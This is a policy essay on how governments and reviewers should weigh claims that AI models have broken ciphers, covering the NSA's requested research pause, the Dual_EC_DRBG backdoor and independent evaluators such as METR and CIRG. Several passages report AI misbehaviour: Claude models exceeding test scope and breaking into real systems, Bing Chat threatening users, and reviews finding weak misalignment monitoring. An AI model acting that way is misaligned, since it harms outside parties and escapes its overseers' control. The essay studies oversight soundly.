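There is a good case for this position, because a new rule is sure to impose burdens, while its benefits are uncertain. A measure aimed at the wrong threat can also leave people worse off than no measure. For example, if a country had believed the November rumour about RSA-2048 and moved all its engineers onto replacing RSA, it would have taken them away from elliptic curves, which probably needed attention more. Waiting a few days for better evidence would have prevented that.

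In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of proof favours delay, and that the evidence governments see is already biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed on its tenth mission, after engineers had discounted warnings partly because the first nine missions had succeeded.

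They also point out that industries have demanded proof as a way to put off regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor advised the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had headed research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

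These examples are less decisive than they look, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair test of demanding proof before acting would also count false alarms. But their point about selective disclosure closely fits the events of 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories and the government had been privately discussing the progress in codebreaking since the summer. Until late November, anyone who relied on published evidence would have underestimated the risk.

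Casper and colleagues think governments should consider evidence, but that how much they need before acting depends on the kind of regulation. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, outside risk assessments, prompt incident reports and whistleblower protection.

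The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would want strong evidence for something as expensive as a shutdown. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, testing and incident reports, although, as Casper and colleagues complain, it did not say how regulators should bring these about. The groups mainly disagree over whether to trust what companies volunteer or require them to report.

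The codebreaking discoveries can be used to argue for or against mandatory reporting. The laboratories say they reported their discoveries to the US government promptly, which suggests that compulsion isn't always necessary. But the public's safety then depended on the goodwill of a few companies, and a company with less to gain from its reputation might have said nothing. A duty to report serious weaknesses in ciphers would impose little burden. Casper and colleagues think the worst outcome of a model registry is some needless paperwork, but a reporting duty would be somewhat riskier, because a government file of unpublished attacks would be one of the most valuable things a foreign spy could steal.

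### Triggers agreed in advance

Another approach is to decide on the response before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes if-then commitments, which take the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". If the protections are not ready, the developer delays the model. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of a model with this ability must be able to stop users from getting such advice and terrorists from stealing the model.

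People who disagree about the future can still agree on such a commitment, because those who expect the capability soon will think they have secured protections, while those who expect it in 50 years will think they have agreed to little more than some testing. No test can show exactly when a model reaches the tripwire, so Karnofsky recommends a buffer that makes the protections compulsory when a model gets close.

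Governments could write similar commitments for ciphers, and public challenges would make good tripwires. For example, an agency could promise to stop buying systems that rely on 256-bit elliptic curves within 90 days of anyone solving the 191-bit problem on Certicom's list. The 65-bit difference would be the buffer. Officials would then not have to decide during a panic whether the result was serious. The tripwire would miss an attacker who kept quiet, though, and it would not have helped in December, when the discoverers had not published anything.

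The Carnegie Endowment's paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The most important risks may be ones that nobody thought to write down. Voluntary promises are unlikely to restrain companies for long when a great deal of money is at stake, and early versions of these promises may need an "escape clause" that releases a company if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Such a clause is understandable, but a company could invoke it in the kind of race the commitment was meant to prevent.

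*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, raises a harder objection by suggesting that people in 2020 might well have agreed to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive its makers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. Triggers are easy to invent with hindsight, and nobody had promised to pause. But the post is right that people tend to get used to capabilities they once found alarming, which is a reason to write the trigger down and name the person who must respond.

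A company can change even a written trigger. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI's framework in 2024 required a pause in development if a model still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. In November 2026, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and restricted the model's more permissive version to approved users. OpenAI may not have broken any promise, because the old rule applied only to the risk left after safeguards and the company has since revised its framework. But a government can't plan around a threshold that the company can rewrite.

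### A faster migration and its dangers

The main official response of December 2026 was to tell everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography sooner. This was an easy choice under the decision rule, because governments already wanted the move because of quantum computers. In the invented example, suppose the threat from quantum computers alone would justify spending $200 million of the $300 million for faster replacement. The AI discovery then has to justify only the other $100 million, and the probability needed drops from 10% to about 3%. This is why the experts Geller interviewed on 3 December could call for calm and still advise businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

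Acting quickly has its own risks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian worries about an upgrade on the scale of Y2K, but without the years of planning and testing. He thinks a rushed migration would cost far more than a planned one and could take down important systems. He cites the recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as a warning of the havoc that network changes can cause.

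His concern belongs on the cost side of the rule. If hurrying adds a 5% chance of an outage that does $4 billion of damage, the expected cost rises by $200 million. That cancels the whole discount from the quantum threat and brings the probability needed back up to 10%. An official can reduce this cost by moving the most exposed systems first and testing each change. On 3 December, NIST similarly advised organisations to accelerate "aggressively" but give priority to high-risk and critical systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the migration a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency, which seems about right for most organisations.

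Secrecy about which cipher was affected added to defenders' work. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the government had briefed his company, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Anyone who followed that advice had to look for almost every use of public-key cryptography. Naming the cipher would have let them start with a shorter list, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. The NSA's guidance gave attackers much the same hint and still left many defenders unsure.

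### The NSA's request for a pause

The US government also tried to slow the research. On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA made the request before the rumours about RSA began, and that it wanted any further work confined to a small team working closely with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, says that Google paused too. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

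VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. He reports that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but had told the government they plausibly could with enough computing power. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed the request. Three news organisations reported it, but they may have talked to some of the same people.

The case for a pause is stronger than many of its critics allow. An attack on a cipher may be only a few pages of mathematics, so a spy could steal it without copying a whole AI model. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared theft by China, and that the laboratories largely police their own security. If the laboratories kept working until they had a practical attack, its theft would be very dangerous, because defenders would still need years to finish replacing the cipher. A pause is also easy to lift. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,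 said on a podcast that the government was right to take charge of such decisions, and called codebreaking a "huge national security issue".

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, disagrees. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes caution about disclosing discoveries but wants to keep it separate from slowing discovery down. She argues that people trust ciphers because researchers have spent decades attacking them in the open, and that nobody can assume mathematical results will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. That gives her an interest in public confidence in cryptography, but not obviously in having AI models attack it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her article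 in their joint statement, have a clearer interest in being free to continue.

The value of the pause depends mostly on how soon somebody else would find the same attack, because the pause doesn't prevent losses that a rival's discovery would cause anyway. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and apply to codebreaking, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead.

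A pause also stops research that defenders need. Researchers have to find out how much the attack can improve, since that determines how fast everyone must switch to replacement ciphers, and they have to test those ciphers before the whole internet depends on them. Letting the work continue with fewer people, better security and strict limits on what they disclose would seem to keep most of the benefit of a pause with less disruption to defensive research. The small team that the *Times* described comes close to that, provided that it also studies the replacements and can warn the public about what it finds.

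The NSA is considering further controls. According to Geo News, these include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users can ask models to do, and a right for the agency to see significant findings first. It is unclear whether the controls would be binding or who would enforce them. They would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict the use and export of strong encryption. Some non-American cryptographers fear that the US government could classify their work and forbid them to read it. Independent experts and large companies think such controls would damage national security, as Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*.

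A right to see findings first is a process rule, and uncertainty about what the models can do is a reason to adopt something like it. Clearances and a lasting pause restrict the research itself, so they need much stronger evidence, including evidence that foreign laboratories would not soon reach the same point. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so if it saw every finding first, it could keep the most useful ones to itself. Soghoian notes that the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of ciphers.

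### Matching actions to evidence

The table below synthesizes the reasoning above and is not any government's policy. It applies to claims that, if true, would endanger systems in use.

| Stage of evidence | Proportionate action | Too much at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | Trace the source, ask the laboratory, and list where the cipher is used | Spending heavily on replacement because of the rumour alone |
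| Announcement | Ask for a sealed review and a test on keys that an outsider chooses. Speed up replacements already planned, starting with the longest-lived secrets | Emergency deadlines for everyone |
| Published method | Pay specialists to check it and estimate its cost. Delay large new purchases that depend on the cipher | Withdrawing working systems |
| Independent check | Set deadlines that match the cost of the attack, and replace the most exposed systems first | Shutting down services that no likely attacker could afford to attack |
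| Repeatable demonstration | Cancel vulnerable keys, and suspend a service if an attack would do more harm than the outage | Shutting down systems that the attack does not reach |

Germany's cybersecurity agency took roughly the step in the first row when it had its cryptographers look into the RSA-2048 rumour. Estonia's suspension of its flawed identity certificates belongs in the last row. It was a shutdown, but a narrow and temporary one, so it was far less disruptive than cancelling every card in the country.

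An official should move down the table faster when a well-informed body with something to lose vouches for a secret result. The December discovery was formally only an announcement, but two governments' codebreakers backed it, which justified setting deadlines for the most sensitive networks. The official should also consider how hard an attack is to carry out. Anthropic's lattice attack had passed an independent check, but the right response was to carry on as planned because nobody could run it.

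Claims sometimes move back up the table, as Chen's did in 2024. A ministry that had cancelled its orders for lattice systems during those eight days would have had to place them again. If it had spent the time listing its lattice systems instead, the list would still have been useful.

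## Who should do the checking

Most of those actions depend on a qualified person examining the evidence. In December 2026, most people who had seen the undisclosed weakness worked for the laboratories or for governments. Soghoian understood that the outside experts who knew about it had promised to keep it secret, and would risk losing access to the most significant event of their career if they broke that promise. So people who hadn't seen the work had to explain it to everyone else. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, found the NSA's guidance unclear and referred readers to four outsiders who had tried to interpret it.

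An ideal checker would see all the evidence, understand it, have no stake in the answer, work quickly and be required to publish its findings. No existing body meets all five conditions, partly because those given access to the evidence usually have to agree to keep it confidential.

### A panel of volunteers

For ciphers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) comes closest to the kind of checker needed. It reviews advances in codebreaking and advises on how to disclose a break and tell the people affected. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, so their employers don't answer for the group's verdicts. The members can't require anyone to show them a paper. They could assess the lattice results in November only because Anthropic chose to share those results with several of them.

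Schneier (2026) noticed in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that the names on the list suggested expertise in public-key cryptography. The group would need other specialists to judge a claimed break of AES. Fourteen members list an American university and none lists a Chinese institution, which could matter if a Chinese laboratory makes the next claim.

Some members also have a stake in the systems they review. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both lattice standards that Anthropic's attack concerns. This is hard to avoid, because the people who best understand attacks on lattices have mostly spent their careers building lattice-based systems. Excluding them would make the panel less competent. The group lists its members' affiliations but not the systems they designed. It would be better for members to declare those systems and publish their reasoning so that others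 can check it.

### Open competitions

NIST's slower method is probably the best way to decide which ciphers to trust. It invites designs from anywhere, publishes them, and gives everyone years to attack them. It chose AES this way from 15 candidates, picking a design by two Belgians. Cryptographers can build a reputation by breaking a candidate, so they have an incentive to find faults. Researchers broke both Rainbow and SIKE before banks depended on them.

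AI systems can help with the checking. In July, Claude weakened HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* cites the attack as a sign that post-quantum methods may prove insecure too, but it is also a sign that NIST's competition works. Matthew Green, now a member of CIRG, discussed the attack the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* and warned that specialists might see it differently.

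But a competition is too slow for an emergency. The post-quantum one took almost eight years to produce standards. In December NIST had to respond like any other agency, and Soghoian complained that it hadn't named any affected algorithm in its statement or linked to the statement from its home page. NIST did say it was reviewing its older standards and would soon bring forward the dates for retiring them. It may have been unable to say more without revealing what the laboratories and the NSA were withholding.

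### Why cryptographers distrust the NSA

The NSA has the widest access and probably the most expertise, but many cryptographers don't trust it. The main reason is a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST made a standard in 2006 after the NSA promoted it. Ciphers need unpredictable numbers for their keys, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can read the traffic.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. At each step it computes *s* × *Q* and releases most of the digits of the result as its output. It then computes *s* × *P* to get the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points made *P* equal to *d* copies of *Q* and kept *d*. Multiplying the output point by *d* gives

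***d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P***

which is the next secret, and with it every later output. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Anyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find *d*.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007, but they couldn't show that anyone knew *d*. In 2013, documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard, and NIST told people to stop using it. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make the weak generator its default, as Techdirt's *Security Researchers Find RSA Even More Completely Compromised By The NSA* (2014) recounts. RSA denied knowingly putting a backdoor in its products.

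People other than those who planted a secret weakness of this kind can exploit it. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had tampered with its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Outside researchers worked out that the intruders had replaced *Q* with a point of their own. Preneel (2026), in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, lists Juniper among the cases that show how built-in means of interception undermine security.

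The NSA strengthened one famous cipher, DES, and apparently sabotaged a later standard. Its warnings against a cipher are still credible, because issuing one may mean giving up a source of intelligence. But when it vouches for something it helped write, someone else should check. In December it urged people to move from older systems to ML-KEM. They don't have to rely on the NSA's word, because a mostly European team designed ML-KEM and it survived an open competition.

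Germany's BSI is separate from the country's foreign intelligence service and has less reason to want weak ciphers, but it apparently had no access to the secret findings. Britain's NCSC did have access, but it is part of GCHQ, the country's codebreaking agency.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When an American agency finds a security flaw, it can warn the maker or keep the flaw for spying. The government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to claim an interest, and those that do discuss what to recommend. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies then decides, by a vote if its members can't agree. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, and how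 valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If they choose disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If they choose secrecy, they reconsider the case within a year.

Soghoian argues that this process leans towards secrecy. He recalls Heartbleed, a flaw made public in 2014 in widely used encryption software. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it, which the NSA denied. In 2015 the agency said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review. That figure doesn't show how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the other 9% were.

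He also thinks the process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components. A software bug fits that definition, and there is a manufacturer to notify. A faster way to compute discrete logarithms fits less well, because it isn't a defect in any one product and no single company could repair it.

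If Soghoian is right, the NSA could have found December's weakness years ago without having to submit it for review. Nobody outside the agency knows whether it did. He thinks people from outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to keep such a weakness secret, since secrecy would have deprived the whole economy of years of preparation. The board includes departments such as Commerce and the Treasury, so extending the charter to mathematical attacks would partly achieve this.

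### What METR saw

Checking an AI model takes different skills from checking a cipher. The UK's AISI can test unreleased models, as it did on a hardened company network, only because the laboratories agree to provide them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has similar agreements.

Official testers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this itself in August, and in October it and Anthropic published separate analyses, so readers could compare them.

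METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, also reviews what laboratories write about their own safety. In its review of a February 2026 report from Anthropic, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report.

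Anthropic's next report, in August, argued that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument in October. They saw only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

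Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it did neither. However, it had left out of the public version of its own report some examples that made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is the model family being assessed.

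On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much closer access for METR. Six METR employees got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto but can still demand cuts in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut is justified.

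The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out three weeks later without most of its best evidence, which Anthropic had removed, saying it could help other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the announcement. Unlike the October reviewers, who had seen little but could publish everything they wrote, the November reviewers saw far more and could show readers much less of it.

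*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives one example, comparing what the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report say about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version described the speed-up as "significantly faster", but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk had been low in July but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

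### Mathematicians on both sides of the laboratory door

OpenAI released its 372 mathematical results in October on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, two of the best-known people in mathematics and physics. The recommendation was not an endorsement of the proofs, because advising on publication is a separate job from refereeing. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. Advice on whether to publish is still valuable, particularly for work that might be dangerous.

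A project called First Proof set AI systems ten research questions, and 30 mathematicians spent two days in June refereeing the answers at Harvard. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers turned down offers to test the AI laboratories' best internal models because they thought a public service should test what the public can use. This kept the project independent of the laboratories, but the organisers learned nothing about the models most likely to produce the next alarming claim.

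The table compares the main bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Access | Expertise | Obstacle to independence | Speed | Must it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG | What laboratories choose to share | Public-key ciphers | Members who designed the systems | Two weeks for the lattice papers | No |
| NIST | Not clear in December | Ciphers, with outside attackers' help | Works closely with the NSA | Days for a statement, years for a competition | In competitions, by its own rules |
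| NSA | The widest | Codebreaking | Gains from attacks nobody else knows | Unknown | No |
| BSI | Apparently none to the secret work | Ciphers | Few obvious ones | Still reviewing the RSA rumour on 30 November | No |
| NCSC | What the NSA shares | Codebreaking | Part of GCHQ | A day after the NSA's warning | No |
| AISI, CAISI | Unreleased models, by agreement | Testing models | Need the laboratories' cooperation | Varies | No |
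| METR | Close to an employee's, at Anthropic | Testing models, judging risk reports | Needs the laboratories' permission | About two months for the October review | Has promised to, subject to cuts |
| Epoch AI | Mostly released models | Benchmarks | OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath test | Days to weeks | No |

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The summary must state how involved outside evaluators were, but the law doesn't require companies to use any. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when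 they report a serious danger, and requires an anonymous internal channel for their reports. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its requirements are similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and has no whistleblower section. Its effective date is 1 January 2027, so nobody had to comply during the December scare. Both laws also face federal opposition, as a 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

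The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to test their most capable models for risks including large-scale cyberattacks, to bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act.

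None of these rules clearly requires a laboratory to tell anyone that its model has found a new attack on a cipher. They define a reportable incident mostly as harm that has already happened or a model escaping control, and a mathematical discovery involves neither. California's whistleblower protection covers only certain employees, so it does not protect an outside cryptographer who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a laboratory.

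### Reviewers who need to be invited back

A laboratory may overstate its model's discovery in one document to look impressive and understate the model's dangers in another to look responsible. An outside reviewer can correct both, but may be reluctant to criticize the laboratory because it decides whether to give the reviewer access again.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank has no such power over its supervisor.

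Anthropic defends relying on a trusted outsider by saying it can't publish everything, since some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Without a trusted outsider, it argues, there would realistically be no outside check. It also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money doesn't seem to be its most pressing problem.

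Gyges is right about authority, but a reviewer without any can still be useful, because people check their files again when they know somebody else will look at them. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff discovered that they had missed a set of records only when they assembled material for METR. That set contained a fourth break-in.

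Companies can also mislead by choosing which reviewers' verdicts to publish. Suppose a reviewer endorses a sound claim 90% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. An endorsement is then 4.5 times as likely for a sound claim as for an unsound one. If the company quietly consults three such reviewers and publishes only the favourable verdicts, an unsound claim will have at least one endorsement 49% of the time, and that ratio falls to about 2. Reviewers could prevent this by announcing each review when it begins. Letting a company veto publication does similar damage. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a critical review to be published in October, but a glowing review under the same terms would have been much weaker evidence.

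Confidentiality is harder to deal with because it is sometimes justified, as it was for the name of the weak cipher. But the information still spread, with less detail. Soghoian notes that Schneier, who had no official role, told readers a reliable source had said P-256 was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. Someone who had seen the work could also have told them how badly it was broken.

### Designing a standing body

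A government that wanted something more dependable could build on CIRG, give the job to an official board, or pay independent evaluators under rules that the laboratories don't write. It would have to settle the same few questions in each case.

The panel needs people who attack ciphers, people who design them, specialists in symmetric ciphers, and engineers who know which ciphers are in use. Members should declare their interests and stand aside when their own design is under attack. In a small field, strict rules could exclude everyone competent, so designers might give evidence to the panel without voting.

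An official board would have more authority but might not last. The US created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major hacks, with members from government and industry. It published a scathing report on Microsoft in 2024. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. A body funded by several governments would be harder to abolish, though those governments might not agree to share a working attack with it.

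Members with security clearances could see what the NSA sees, but they would need the government's permission to publish. Requiring clearances would also exclude most foreign experts, and a third of CIRG's members list no American university. It seems better to clear a few members for the rare cases that need it and otherwise use a narrow confidentiality agreement that covers the method but not the verdict and expires on a fixed date.

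The body could confirm receipt of a claim within three days and say whether it had seen the method, then give a first verdict in two weeks, as CIRG did. Some questions take longer. The dispute over the XSL attack on AES lasted three years, and a panel that had to answer in two weeks might have guessed. The body must be able to answer "undecided" and say what would settle the question. It would also need to turn cases away, or AI-written papers would soon take up all its time.

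A panel could grade its statements as American intelligence analysts do, under a directive that ties words to probabilities. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Analysts also state their confidence in each judgement separately, based on the quality of their sources. A panel could write that an attack is very likely valid, that it is likely to cost more than $10 million per key, and that its confidence in the second judgement is low because nobody has run the attack. Banks would have learned far more from that in December than they did from "significant threat".

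The usual objection to such figures is that they look more precise than they are. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a deeper objection, because she doubts that anyone can develop safety standards while relying on evaluators' opaque judgement. Stating that judgement as a percentage doesn't make it less opaque. She also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her objection is much stronger for misalignment than for ciphers, because with ciphers a panel can show how it counted an attack's operations even if it hides the key step. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

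A panel that can't publish everything can at least describe what is missing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the passages Anthropic had removed and judged whether removing them was fair. Examining several companies at once also helps, because no single company can then end the project by withdrawing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

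A panel that checks claims about frontier AI should have to publish its disagreements, so that it can't present a majority view as unanimous. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's analysts disagreed, and the classified report included their dissent. The version the government released to the public that month left it out, and the dissenters turned out to be right. The panel should also publish how many members took each side and why, because otherwise a company or newspaper might quote a lone dissenter as if the panel were evenly split.
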